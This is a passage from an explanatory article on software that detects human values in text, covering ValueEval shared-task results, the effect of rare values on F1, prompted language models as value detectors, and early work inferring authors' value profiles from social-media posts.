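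More labelled data helped about as much as averaging. Adding nearly 1,900 labelled arguments to a training set of about 5,500 raised Balikas's score from 0.53 to 0.55. The Munich team instead had a first version of its system label new arguments, but the system trained on these scored only 0.54. The team also tried giving rare values more weight in the loss, but dropped this after it slightly lowered the score in early tests.

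### Results on arguments in 2023

The Munich team's macro-F1 of 0.56 was the best of 39 teams on the main test set of 1,576 arguments. The organisers' own BERT model scored 0.42, and flagging every value in every argument would have scored 0.26. These scores are averages across values, and the scores for individual values vary widely. The table shows four of the easiest values and the four hardest from the results of Kiesel and colleagues. Each value's share of arguments is calculated from the F1 score for flagging every argument, which gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to that share.

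| Value | Approximate share of test arguments | F1 for flagging everything | F1 of BERT | Best F1 of any submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism–nature | 9% | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Security–personal | 34% | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Universalism–concern | 37% | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Self-direction–action | 25% | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Face | 6% | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Humility | 5% | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
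| Stimulation | 5% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Hedonism | 2% | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.39 |

The last column overstates performance because it uses the highest-scoring submission for each value, chosen after the results were known. The test set has only about two dozen arguments for hedonism, so a few lucky guesses could change the ranking. The winning system scored 0.29 for hedonism and 0.19 for humility.

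Rarity explains much of the pattern. For the system that Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti (2023) discuss in *A Discussion on Open Issues Regarding Human Value Detection in Arguments*, the correlation between a value's frequency and its F1 was 0.72. Nature is the exception, since it is only a little more common than face (protecting one's public image) but far easier to detect. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that nature has its own vocabulary, with words such as "whaling", "zoos" and "farming". Arguments about face have no comparable set of words.

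Some of the recorded errors are also disputable. One argument in favour of an inclusive European society says that integration needs some rules and does not mean giving up European culture. Ferrara and colleagues' system labelled it with tradition, which the readers had also chosen, and with four other values, which were counted as errors. They argue that two of the four are reasonable: conformity–rules, because the argument calls for rules, and universalism–concern, because integration involves equality. Other readers might have chosen either one.

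The leading systems made partly different errors. Kiesel and colleagues found that 74% of the labels were detected by at least one of the top five teams' systems, but only 44% by all five. Combining the systems by vote still did not beat the best single system. Requiring more votes removed false labels and lost correct ones at about the same rate.

### Results on sentences in 2024

Nine teams entered the 2024 competition, and the best macro-F1 was 0.39. The winning team, Hierocles of Alexandria, trained a multilingual encoder, so it could use the texts in their nine original languages instead of machine translations. It was also the only team to use sentence order. Its input for each sentence included the previous two sentences, with markers for the values they referred to. These markers came from the scholars' labels during training and from the system's own earlier predictions during the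 test. The encoder was very large, so context alone may not explain the team's lead.

In *Arthur Schopenhauer at Touché 2024* (2024), Yunis describes the runner-up, which assigned each sentence a single value or "no label" because about 94% of the labelled sentences had one value or none. Giving rare values more weight in the loss improved the results for some of them but lowered the overall score, so he combined two models trained with the weights and two trained without. He left out humility because his early models could not predict it at all. The winner did try to detect humility but scored 0 on it. Yunis's system scored 0.35 overall, compared with 0.28 for the best system that relied on English translations and 0.24 for the organisers' BERT model.

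A second task was to say whether a text presents a value as attained or constrained. Scores were much higher, with two teams at 0.83, but BERT scored 0.81 and random guessing 0.52. The organisers tested this step only on values that the scholars had already marked. In practice the software would first have to find the value, which is much harder. Even with a perfect score, it would not detect whether the writer approves of the value.

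Yunis's models predicted one answer per sentence, attained or constrained, without taking the value as input. One answer cannot be right for both values in a sentence such as "The new police powers will make the streets safer but stop people protesting" (an invented example), where the powers attain societal security but constrain freedom of action. The approach still tied for first place, presumably because few sentences refer to more than one value.

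### The arithmetic of rare values

A detector can classify most sentences correctly and still be wrong most of the times it reports a value, because few sentences express any given value. In the 2024 collection, for example, 1.2% of sentences refer to self-direction–thought. If a detector found half of these and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, then in 10,000 sentences it would find 60 of the 120 that refer to the value and wrongly flag 198 others. Only 60 of its 258 flags, or 23%, would be right.

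The next table applies the same detector to values of different frequency.

| Sentences with the value, out of 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1,500 | 140 | 91% | 0.65 |
| 860 (as for societal security in 2024) | 430 | 183 | 70% | 0.58 |
| 120 (as for self-direction–thought) | 60 | 198 | 23% | 0.32 |
| 20 (as for humility) | 10 | 200 | 5% | 0.09 |

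The detector distinguishes the two kinds of sentence equally well in every row. Its F1 falls from 0.65 to 0.09 only because sentences without the value increasingly outnumber those with it. If 1.2% of sentences express the value, the detector would have to cut its false flags from 2% to 0.6% of the sentences without it, while keeping all its correct flags, for half of its flags to be right.

False flags also make authors look more alike than they are. At these rates, 1,000 sentences by an average author would produce about 26 flags for self-direction–thought, about 20 of them false. An author who refers to the value twice as often would get about 32, only 22% more. A few dozen sentences would not be enough to tell the two authors apart.

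### Why the two years' scores are not comparable

The best score fell from 0.56 in 2023 to 0.39 in 2024. The organisers trained a BERT model for each competition, and its score also fell, from 0.42 to 0.24. The second task was therefore harder, and the lower best score does not mean that the software got worse.

Kiesel and colleagues attribute the lower scores in 2024 mainly to the values being rarer. About a third of the 2023 test arguments refer to personal security, compared with 2% of the 2024 sentences, and the best score for that value fell from 0.80 to 0.42. Nearly every argument appeals to some value, whereas half of the news and manifesto sentences refer to none. Different readers also labelled the two datasets under different rules, and the 2024 scheme left out objectivity as a value.

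The organisers applied the 2023 winner to the 2024 sentences without retraining it, and its score fell from 0.56 to 0.20. Some of that fall was unavoidable because the 2024 task was harder. But the system, which had easily beaten BERT in 2023, also did worse than a BERT model trained on the 2024 data. Its advantage had depended on training and testing with the same kind of text and the same labelling rules. It had also learned its probabilities from texts in which most values are much more common, so those probabilities were probably too high for news sentences. It is reasonable to expect a similar loss when applying a published detector to a new kind of text, such as private messages, unless a check against new labels shows otherwise.

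### Filtering out sentences first

Because rare values produce so many false flags, it seems sensible to remove sentences that carry no value before looking for particular values. Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested this in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, using the English version of the 2024 collection and a small DeBERTa model that runs on a consumer graphics card.

Their detector for whether a sentence carries any value had an F1 of 0.73, only slightly above the 0.67 that flagging every sentence would score. That baseline is high because about 51% of the test sentences carry a value.

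They then used this detector as a filter. If it gave a sentence a low probability of carrying any value, the system assigned none. Otherwise, a second model predicted which of the 19 values the sentence expressed. The filtered system had a macro-F1 of 0.302, compared with 0.316 for a single model with the same input features and no filter.

Strict filtering hurts because the second model never receives the sentences that the filter wrongly rejects, so it cannot find the values in them. If the filter keeps 90% of the sentences that carry a value and the second model recognises half of those, the system finds 45% of the cases, rather than the 50% it would find without the filter. This loss could be worthwhile if the filter removed enough false positives. But the filter is given the same sentence as the second model and is far from accurate, so it lets through many sentences without values.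 Yeste and Rosso chose the filter threshold that gave the best final score, a very permissive 0.10, and the filter still did not help.

A second idea was to use the structure of Schwartz's circle, in which the 19 values fall into larger groups. These groups are more common than single values and might be easier to detect. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) tested eight overlapping groups in four opposing pairs. Two of the pairs are openness to change and conservation, and self-enhancement and self-transcendence. The other two each divide the whole circle in half, one by personal or social focus and the other by concern with growth or self-protection. Each score in the table is the average for the two groups in a pair, and the scores for flagging every sentence are calculated from the shares.

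| Pair of groups | Share of test sentences | F1 for flagging everything | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth / self-protection | 25% / 35% | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Social focus / personal focus | 28% / 27% | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Self-transcendence / self-enhancement | 12% / 18% | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Openness to change / conservation | 8% / 20% | 0.24 | 0.42 |

The more common groups have higher scores, but flagging everything would also score higher for them. The improvement over that baseline is largest for self-transcendence and self-enhancement. The models detected conservation much better than openness, with scores of 0.50 and 0.34. Yeste and Rosso suggest that language about rules and tradition is easier to recognise than implicit references to novelty and autonomy.

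The models could detect the groups, but using them as filters did not reliably improve the detection of individual values. For the 11 growth values, for example, the best filtered system scored 0.271 and the best single model without a filter scored 0.286. Filtering made results significantly worse for growth, self-protection and personal focus, and did not reliably improve them for the other groups. Each system was trained only once, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are uncertain, but the direction agrees with the earlier study.

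These experiments also show that a filter can appear to improve a detector when it doesn't. When Yeste and Rosso first removed the sentences that seemed to carry no value and scored only the rest, F1 for growth and self-protection rose from 0.58 to 0.77, but on the full test set it was still 0.58. Removing sentences without values makes every value more common among those that remain, which raises F1 even if the detector has not improved, as in the table of rare values.

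Yeste and Rosso tested only strict filters. For future work, they propose a softer system that uses the probability of a group to raise or lower the probabilities of its values, without ruling any out.

### What improved the scores

Choosing a better threshold helped more than any filter. In the January study, the basic model scored 0.282 with the usual threshold of 0.5 and 0.315 after Yeste and Rosso chose a threshold on separate data. The same change raised a RoBERTa model's score from 0.267 to 0.309. Changing the threshold needed no new training and improved the score in every run. Adding the previous two sentences, counts of psychologically relevant words, or the text's likely topics raised the score by at most 0.005, which is within the variation between runs. Averaging three models gave their best score, 0.332, which beats the best English entry of 2024 but not the multilingual winner's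 0.39.

Thresholds chosen from few examples can overfit them. When Yeste and Rosso set a separate threshold for each group in the February study, the basic model's score for openness and conservation fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the test sentences because the thresholds had fitted chance patterns in the data used to choose them.

The remaining errors arise at least partly because some values are rare and others lack characteristic words. In the January study, values found in fewer than 2% of sentences had an average F1 of 0.24, compared with 0.40 for those found in more than 4%. But tradition scored 0.47 despite appearing in only 1.4% of sentences, while freedom of action scored 0.22 and appeared in 3.5%. Tradition has characteristic words, such as those for religion, customs and heritage, whereas people can express a wish for independence in almost any words. More labelled sentences would probably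 help with humility, which has only 31 examples in the test set. They would help less with freedom of action, which already has over 1,600 examples in the training set.

The software has a modest tendency to confuse values that are close together on Schwartz's circle. Common values are involved in more errors, so Yeste and Rosso adjusted for frequency. After the adjustment, the ten most confused pairs were 3.3 steps apart on average, compared with 5.0 expected by chance. They included stimulation with hedonism, and universalism–concern with universalism–tolerance. Such errors are less damaging than the F1 scores suggest. Mistaking one kind of universalism for another still places the sentence in the right part of the circle, while mistaking universalism for power does not, but both errors count equally in macro-F1.

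## Language models that detect values from instructions alone

A general language model, of the kind behind chatbots, can attempt to detect values from written instructions, without the thousands of labelled sentences an encoder needs for training. Researchers call this zero-shot prompting, or few-shot prompting if the instructions include a handful of worked examples. Switching from 19 values to ten takes only a new prompt, but researchers still need labelled texts to test how well the prompt works.

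### From prompt to labels

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, published the full prompt behind their experiments. It has four parts:

1. The task, which is to identify the Schwartz values present in a target sentence.
2. The names of the 19 values, each with a one-line definition. The one for self-direction–thought is "Freedom to cultivate one's own ideas and abilities".
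3. The answer format: a list of value names separated by commas, or the word NONE, and nothing else.
4. The target sentence, with some of the surrounding text in certain versions.

Suppose the target sentence is "We must guard our borders" (an invented example) and the model replies "Security: societal, Patriotism, Security: societal". A short program compares each item with the 19 value names. It drops "Patriotism", which is not on the list, and the repeated label. The sentence gets a 1 for societal security and a 0 for the other 18 values. If the model replies "NONE", the sentence gets a 0 for all 19.

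Most models follow such a format reliably. For each of the three language models Yeste and Rosso used, fewer than 0.2% of replies were unreadable. But in the tests for *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Phi-3-Medium gave a usable answer for only 57.7% of texts.

A list of names comes without probabilities, so researchers cannot adjust a threshold, which was the cheapest way to improve an encoder. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MoVa*, get round this by having the model answer 1 or 0 for each value. Before a language model produces a word or digit, it computes a probability for each candidate, and they combine two of these:

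probability of the value = P("1") / (P("1") + P("0"))

If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.6 and "0" a probability of 0.2, the result is 0.75. The method works only if the model's provider reveals these probabilities.

### GPT-4o in the 2024 competition

One of the nine teams in ValueEval 2024, Erich Fromm, relied on prompting. It gave GPT-4o the 19 value descriptions from the scholars' labelling guide and told it to choose at most one value per sentence. Its macro-F1 was 0.25, compared with 0.39 for the winner and 0.24 for the organisers' BERT model. GPT-4o therefore did about as well as an ordinary trained encoder without being given any labelled sentences, but it scored far below the best encoder.

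The results that Kiesel and colleagues give for individual values differ much more than the overall scores.

| Value | Share of sentences | GPT-4o | BERT | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 0.2% | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Self-direction–thought | 1.2% | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Tradition | 1.3% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Achievement | 6.3% | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Power–resources | 5.0% | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

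GPT-4o had the best score on humility of any team's system. The encoders had too few examples of humility to learn from, whereas GPT-4o's general training had already covered the concept. The score is still poor, and the test has so few cases of humility that a handful of sentences could change it.

GPT-4o lacked labeled examples, and Power–resources illustrates why they help. An encoder can learn from a couple of thousand examples which mentions of money the scholars counted as expressing this value, but a model given only a description has to guess.

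### Encoders against much larger models

Yeste and Rosso compared the two approaches in May 2026 on the English version of the same collection. They trained two sizes of the encoder DeBERTa, with 184 million and 435 million parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts). They also ran three language models zero-shot: Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (72 billion) and Mistral Large (123 billion).

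They also tested each model on three inputs: the target sentence alone, the sentence with up to two sentences on either side, and the sentence with its document (for the encoders, as much of it as fitted). They ran every version with and without two short reference passages about values. Each cell below gives the macro-F1 without the passages, then with them.

| Model | Sentence alone | Neighbouring sentences | Document |
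|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, 184 million | 0.260 / 0.273 | 0.280 / 0.301 | 0.285 / 0.314 |
| DeBERTa, 435 million | 0.242 / 0.258 | 0.207 / 0.231 | 0.280 / 0.294 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.198 / 0.219 | 0.194 / 0.217 | 0.181 / 0.202 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.215 / 0.241 | 0.193 / 0.218 | 0.171 / 0.194 |
| Mistral Large, 123 billion | 0.208 / 0.236 | 0.216 / 0.241 | 0.202 / 0.220 |

The best encoder, DeBERTa, scored 0.314 and the best language models scored 0.241, although Mistral Large is more than 600 times DeBERTa's size. DeBERTa had trained on 44,758 sentences labelled by the same scholars under the same rules as the test, and the language models had trained on none of them, so the result doesn't show that DeBERTa is better at detecting values in general. Some of its advantage would probably disappear on other texts, as the 2023 winner's did on the 2024 sentences. The table also doesn't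 isolate the effect of size, because the three language models come from different developers.

More context generally helped the encoders but not the language models. Adding the document raised the two encoders' scores by 0.025 and 0.038, but lowered Gemma's by 0.017, Qwen's by 0.044 and Mistral's slightly. An encoder can learn during training how much the surrounding text matters for the target sentence, whereas a prompted model has only the instruction and may assign the target a value that belongs to the sentence next to it. However, the larger DeBERTa encoder scored lowest when given the neighbouring sentences.

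The language models had the best score on only three of the 19 values. Qwen led on humility and self-direction–thought, and Mistral on hedonism. All three are among the four rarest values in the test, which fits GPT-4o's result in 2024.

### Relevant passages and random ones

The reference passages came from a collection of 58 that Yeste and Rosso assembled, with 19 definitions, 25 labelling guidelines and 14 passages on how values relate or differ. According to one of these, keeping a family or neighbourhood safe points to personal security, while defending borders points to societal security.

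The software converts the input and all 58 passages into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and chooses the two passages whose lists are closest to the input's. Among sentences in which the scholars had marked a value, using the target sentence alone as input retrieved at least one passage about a marked value 41.3% of the time. Picking two passages at random would do so about 19% of the time.

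The passages improved every score in the table, by 0.013 to 0.030. They might have helped by clarifying the particular sentence, or any text about values might help. To distinguish these explanations, Yeste and Rosso repeated some of the tests with two passages drawn at random. They retrained the encoder with random passages so that it had the same chance to learn from them.

| Model and input | Score with no passages | Gain from random passages | Further gain from relevant ones |
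|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, 184 million, document | 0.285 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 3, sentence alone | 0.198 | 0.008 | 0.013 |
| Gemma 3, neighbouring sentences | 0.194 | 0.000 | 0.024 |
| Gemma 3, document | 0.181 | 0.001 | 0.020 |

Random passages gave the encoder nearly all the benefit of selected ones. It is trained repeatedly on the same 58 passages, so it can learn the definitions regardless of which two accompany a given sentence. Gemma does not learn between sentences, and its prompt already defines all 19 values, so more general text adds little. It benefits from a passage that explains the specific distinction needed to classify the sentence. Anyone using a prompted model therefore has reason to work on choosing better passages, but the choice hardly matters for a trained encoder.

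Passages can also mislead the encoder. When they changed its labels for a sentence, the full set of labels went from wrong to right in 23% of cases and from right to wrong in 20%. In one document, passages on societal security helped the encoder correct its label for a sentence about immigration and living standards, but the encoder also added societal security to another sentence, which the scholars had labelled only with conformity–rules.

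Yeste and Rosso describe their language-model scores as a lower bound. They used one prompt throughout to keep the comparisons fair, and did not try worked examples, step-by-step reasoning or further training. The three models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the score of 0.241 doesn't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

### All the values at once

Researchers can ask a model about each value in a separate prompt or about all of them in one prompt. Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches with GPT-4o-mini on Reddit comments labelled with moral foundations. Asking about all the foundations in one prompt raised F1 for authority from 0.21 to 0.43, and for sanctity (another name for purity) from 0.14 to 0.38.

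They then asked about one foundation at a time again, but included the model's earlier answers for the other four. F1 rose by 0.09 to 0.29 over separate prompts without those answers, about as much as with the single prompt. So the improvement seems to come from considering the other foundations when judging each one.

Adding definitions, examples or a request for reasoning did not significantly improve results further on the moral foundations. Definitions did seem to help with morality as cooperation, a less familiar scheme, where the prompt with definitions scored best on four of the seven categories. Like Yeste and Rosso's control, this suggests that a definition helps when it gives the model information it does not already have.

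Chen and colleagues used the same all-at-once prompt for Schwartz values. On the American arguments in Kiesel and colleagues' 2022 collection, GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 of 0.44, higher than that of a BERT model trained on such arguments. On ValueNet's everyday situations, DeepSeek-V3 was 64% accurate at classifying an action as supporting, opposing or unrelated to a value, which was also better than a trained BERT model.

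A third collection contains chatbot answers to provocative questions. Two specially trained models did best on material similar to their training data, but GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 did better on unfamiliar material, both with 87% accuracy.

The researchers also ran the prompt on an older 40-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which each item is meant to measure one value. GPT-4o-mini found the intended value every time, but it also found at least one other value in 17 items. For example, it labelled an item about curiosity with stimulation as well as self-direction. These values are adjacent on Schwartz's circle, so the overlap may be real. The result also shows that a model prompted about relevance readily returns values the writer did not mean to express.

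### Presence first, stance second

The software in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* first identifies which of Schwartz's original ten values are present in a text, then determines whether the writer is for or against them, which a researcher can't tell from a list of values alone. It was built to judge advice written by language models.

First, GPT-4.1-mini lists the values that are present. Its instructions are to count a value only if removing it would change the recommendation, and to leave out any value it is less than 80% sure of. Then GPT-4.1 scores each listed value +1 if the advice favours acting on it, −1 if the advice goes against it, and 0 if the advice discusses it without taking a side. Both prompts include worked examples. In one, the advice is to put safety first even if that means giving up some freedom. The first step lists security and self-direction. The second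 step gives security +1 and, by the same rule, should give self-direction −1, whereas a label that only recorded presence would treat the two alike.

The software agreed with human labels at a kappa of about 0.62. The sample was 240 texts according to the paper's main text, but 160 according to its appendix. Two people labelling the same kind of advice reached 0.81, so the software still falls well short of a second human reader.

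The two-step method would probably do worse on people's own posts than on advice. Advice usually ends in a recommendation, which gives both steps something definite to judge, but many posts recommend nothing. The strict first step also removes passing references to values, and the second step cannot restore them. This strictness makes sense for judging one piece of advice, but faint signals repeated over many posts might be worth keeping when estimating what a person cares about.

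### Ratings and worked examples

Some tasks require measuring how strongly a text expresses a value, not only detecting it. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, reorder people's X feeds according to the values they want to see. GPT-4o receives a post with its images and links, definitions of the 19 values, and two example posts that the researchers had rated by hand. In a single reply, it rates the post from 0 to 6 on every value.

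The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the software multiplies each rating by its weight and adds the results. If a user sets caring to 1 and achievement to −0.5, a post rated 4 for caring and 3 for achievement scores 4 − 1.5, or 2.5. Higher-scoring posts appear nearer the top.

A rating of 0 covers both posts that lack a value and posts that contradict it. That suits a feed, since a user who wants more tradition presumably wants neither kind. But in a study of authors, it would make someone who attacks tradition look the same as someone who never mentions it.

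On 4,562 posts from Epstein and colleagues' collection, GPT-4o's ratings were on average 0.95 points from the readers' consensus, while a single reader's were 1.07 points from the consensus of the others. This looks better than Epstein and colleagues' own result, in which GPT-4o with instructions alone matched a reader's ranking of the values less well than another reader did. The two results came from different prompts and different measures. A rater that gives low scores to values that most readers also score low will have a small average error, even if it often misses the value that stands out in a post.

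Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also tested the ratings by showing 141 people two versions of their own X feed, one in the usual order and one ranked by a value the person rated highly, and asking which contained more of that value. People chose correctly in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. They were always right about nature, but only 47.1% of the time about conformity–interpersonal.

Two fixed examples cannot cover many of the ways people express a value. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, instead look up examples for each argument. Their system labels arguments from Chinese debating competitions with the ten values, using definitions and, where available, similar arguments that people have already labelled. It also averages the scores from repeated runs. Its F1 was 0.82, against 0.64 for GPT-4o with direct instructions. Recall improved more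 (from 0.65 to 0.91) than precision (from 0.63 to 0.74). The system differs from the plain prompt in several ways, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the examples.

### Newer models, and why the scores differ so much

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (July 2026) includes some of the newest models tested on this task. The prompt lists the ten value names without definitions, and the model has to rank the three that best fit a short Russian text. The two best models were Gemma-4-26B, whose first choice matched the reference label for 85.9% of the 1,000 texts, and Qwen3.6-27B, with 80.6%. Both are much smaller than the strongest models of late 2026. The average over 20 models was 68.3%, or 89.2% if a match anywhere in the top three counts.

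The Russian test is far easier than Yeste and Rosso's, so the difference between 0.2 and 0.86 doesn't show how much Gemma improved in one generation.

The first is the choice of texts. Two other language models, ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini, labelled 43,165 candidate texts and assigned the same main value to only about a third of them. The researchers discarded the others and kept the 100 highest-scoring texts for each value, which removed most of the unclear cases before the test.

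F1 also depends on how often a value appears. In the balanced test, each value is the right answer for 100 of the 1,000 texts, whereas many values appear in 1 or 2% of news sentences. A model that is 86% accurate on this test, with its errors spread evenly, has an F1 of 0.86 for each value. With the same true and false positive rates, its F1 would be only about 0.55 for a value found in 1.2% of sentences.

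Even that is optimistic, because the model always had to name a value. About half of news sentences express no value, and a detector must learn not to assign them one.

The reference labels also favour language models. Individual human readers chose the reference label 78.1% of the time, less often than Gemma did, perhaps because Gemma labels texts somewhat like the two language models that picked the reference labels. But the effect on the average score seems small. The models averaged 70.6% accuracy on the 611 texts where both human readers confirmed the label, and 68.3% on the full set.

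In half of their errors, the models confused neighbouring values on the circle, about twice the share expected by chance. Several of the confusions ran mainly in one direction. The models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. In the cases that the researchers examined, a concern for everyone had typically become kindness towards particular people. The models also mislabelled conformity as security much more often than the reverse.

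One-sided errors matter when someone adds up the labels to describe a person or group. Across all the texts, the models overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0 points. Collecting more texts from the same author would not correct this bias, because the models would repeat the same mistakes in the new texts.

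## From social-media posts to a profile of the author

A value detector labels one post at a time. To describe the person who wrote the posts, researchers have to combine hundreds or thousands of labels into one weight per value, then check the weights against a questionnaire the same person filled in. Few studies include this check.

### Two routes from text to profile

The simplest method is to count the references to values in a person's posts. Suppose Frida posts in a neighbourhood forum where people mostly discuss burglaries, and a detector finds 100 such references in her posts.

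| Value | Frida's references | Her share | Average share among the forum's users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 40 | 40% | 50% | −10 |
| Self-direction | 30 | 30% | 20% | +10 |
| Universalism | 20 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Tradition | 10 | 10% | 10% | 0 |

Dividing each of Frida's counts by her total corrects for how much she writes. Otherwise, someone who posts ten times as often would seem to care ten times as much about everything. Comparing her with other users of the forum corrects for its topic. Security is her most frequent value, but she mentions it less than they do, and she stands out for self-direction instead. This comparison can overcorrect, because people who care about security may be more likely to join a forum about burglaries. Their choice of forum would then be evidence of their values, which the comparison discards.

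Counting references to values rests on the assumption that people refer more often to the values that matter more to them. Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues (2020) state this explicitly in *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*. They don't require the references to be favourable, so someone who cares about security should use both "safe" and "dangerous" more often than other people do.

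The other route uses no value labels. Researchers collect texts and questionnaires from the same people and train a model to predict the questionnaire scores from word use. The model can use words that don't refer to values, such as "we" if people who care about tradition write it more often. It can also learn that mentioning burglary reveals little about a person in a place where everyone mentions it. However, this approach needs many people who have supplied both texts and answers, and what the model learns may hold only for those people or that website.

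### Early results from word counts

Jilin Chen and three colleagues used the second approach in 2014 with 799 Reddit users, who completed a short version of the PVQ. They analysed each user's latest 1,000 contributions with LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that counts words in categories such as anger, family and money. According to Ponizovskiy and colleagues, no category correlated above 0.18 with any value, but the categories together explained 13.8% to 18.2% of the variation in scores. That is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.4.

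Chen's team also trained classifiers to separate people above the median on a value from people below it. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen high scorer above a randomly chosen low scorer. Guessing gives 0.5. Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues (2017) report in *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours* that the best classifiers from Chen's team scored between 0.56 and 0.61. If the scores follow a bell curve, an AUROC of 0.60 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.22. Part of the earlier 0.4 may therefore have come from chance patterns in the sample, which a model with many word categories can easily fit.

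In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) asked 767 people to write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives, and for another six about what they had done in the past week. The participants also filled in the Schwartz Value Survey, the forerunner of the PVQ. Software then grouped words that tended to occur together in the essays on values into 16 themes, including religion, honesty and family. A person who used 4 empathy words in every 100 scored 4% for empathy.

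The themes matched the survey in sensible ways. People who wrote more about religion scored higher on tradition and lower on self-direction. But the correlations were weak, mostly between 0.1 and 0.2. Boyd and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire is the inadequate measure, partly because the essay themes were better than the survey at predicting what people wrote about their week. That comparison favours the essays, since each person wrote the essay and the account of their week in the same session, and a fondness for certain words would carry over from one to the other.

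They illustrate the mismatch with one participant's essay about honesty, hard work and a positive attitude. They think it shows a coherent set of principles that the person's ten survey scores don't convey. But the scores also show something missing from the essay, which is that power was by far this person's least important value, at −1.72. Few people asked to describe their values would think to mention one they don't care about.

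Ponizovskiy and colleagues built a dictionary for measuring values by counting words. Experts assigned candidate words to Schwartz's ten values, and the team kept 1,068 that tended to occur alongside other words for the same value in at least two of four large collections of text. A person's score for a value is the rate at which they use its words, minus the rate at which they use value words in general. The subtraction imitates the centring of questionnaire scores.

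In *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022) later applied the same dictionary to short life stories and to stories that people made up about ambiguous material.

| What people wrote | Correlation of dictionary scores with a values questionnaire |
|---|---|
| Essays on their values and their past week | 0.12 to 0.31 for the seven values with a significant link |
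| Facebook updates | 0.10 to 0.16 for the six values with a significant link |
| Life stories, first study | 0.07 on average |
| Life stories, second study | 0.12 on average |
| Stories about ambiguous material | 0.01 on average |

The first two rows leave out the values with no significant link, so they look somewhat better than the others. Even so, the dictionary did best when researchers asked people to write about their values. The Facebook figures, from 1,339 users, are more typical of what it can extract from everyday posts.

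The writing task also affected which values appeared. Fischer and colleagues asked for one story about a positive experience and one about a great challenge, and achievement was more prominent in the stories than in the same people's questionnaires. Stories about meeting a challenge tend to be about success, regardless of who writes them.

Dictionary scores are also unstable over time. Ponizovskiy and colleagues compared posts that 1,235 bloggers wrote in 2003 and 2004, typically about eight months apart. The centred scores from the two years correlated at 0.32 on average, ranging from 0.16 for power to 0.63 for tradition. Adults' questionnaire scores, by comparison, correlate at about 0.7 over four years. If we take 0.32 as the reliability of a text score, the square-root rule limits that score's correlation with any questionnaire to about 0.57.

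### High scores from a small sample

Silva, Lo and Lim (2020) got much better results in *On Predicting Personal Values of Social Media Users using Community-Specific Language Features*. They recruited 125 undergraduates in Singapore, who completed the Schwartz Value Survey and shared 383,335 Facebook posts, about 3,000 each. The task was to predict whether each student scored in the upper or lower half of the group on each of five broad values.

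Silva and colleagues changed the LIWC method in two ways. They added words from Singlish, the local English-based creole, such as "chim" for "difficult". They also let the predictions for values influence one another, so that a low prediction for conservation raised the one for openness to change. Their final model, which also used the interests and groups on students' profiles, had AUROCs ranging from 0.72 for hedonism to 0.87 for self-transcendence. IBM's commercial service for inferring personality and values averaged about 0.52 on the same posts, barely better than guessing.

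These scores probably overstate how well the method would work on new students. An ordinary model using all of LIWC's roughly 90 categories averaged 0.53. Keeping only the 15 most useful categories for each value raised this to about 0.70, before the team added any Singlish or links between values. The researchers chose 15 because that number worked best on these same students. If they also used all 125 students to pick the categories, the students used for testing had already influenced the model. With so few people and so many categories, some categories will separate the two halves by luck.

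A much larger study suggests that records of behaviour other than writing are about as informative about values as Chen's word counts. Kalimeri and colleagues recruited 7,633 Americans, who filled in questionnaires and let the researchers log a month of their web browsing or phone use. Using the websites people visited and the apps they opened, a model could separate high from low scorers on Schwartz values with an AUROC of around 0.60, with the best results for conservation (0.63) and universalism (0.62). Predictions from the same records were better for gender (0.90) and for whether someone was a Democrat or a Republican (0.70).

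### Value profiles and arguments on Reddit

In *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?*, Van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues (2023) examined whether people with different values disagree more. They applied the counting method to 11.4 million Reddit comments by about 19,000 users. They also used an existing dataset of paired posts that readers had marked as agreeing, neutral or disagreeing. The pairs came from five forums, on Brexit, climate change, Black Lives Matter, the Democrats and the Republicans.

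The method has four steps:

1. Collect up to 1,000 recent comments per user from anywhere on Reddit, leaving out entertainment and adult forums, forums with few comments, and text in other languages.
2. Have a BERT model decide, for each of the ten values, whether a comment relates to it.
3. Add up each user's labels and divide by the user's total.
4. Measure how similar two users' profiles are.

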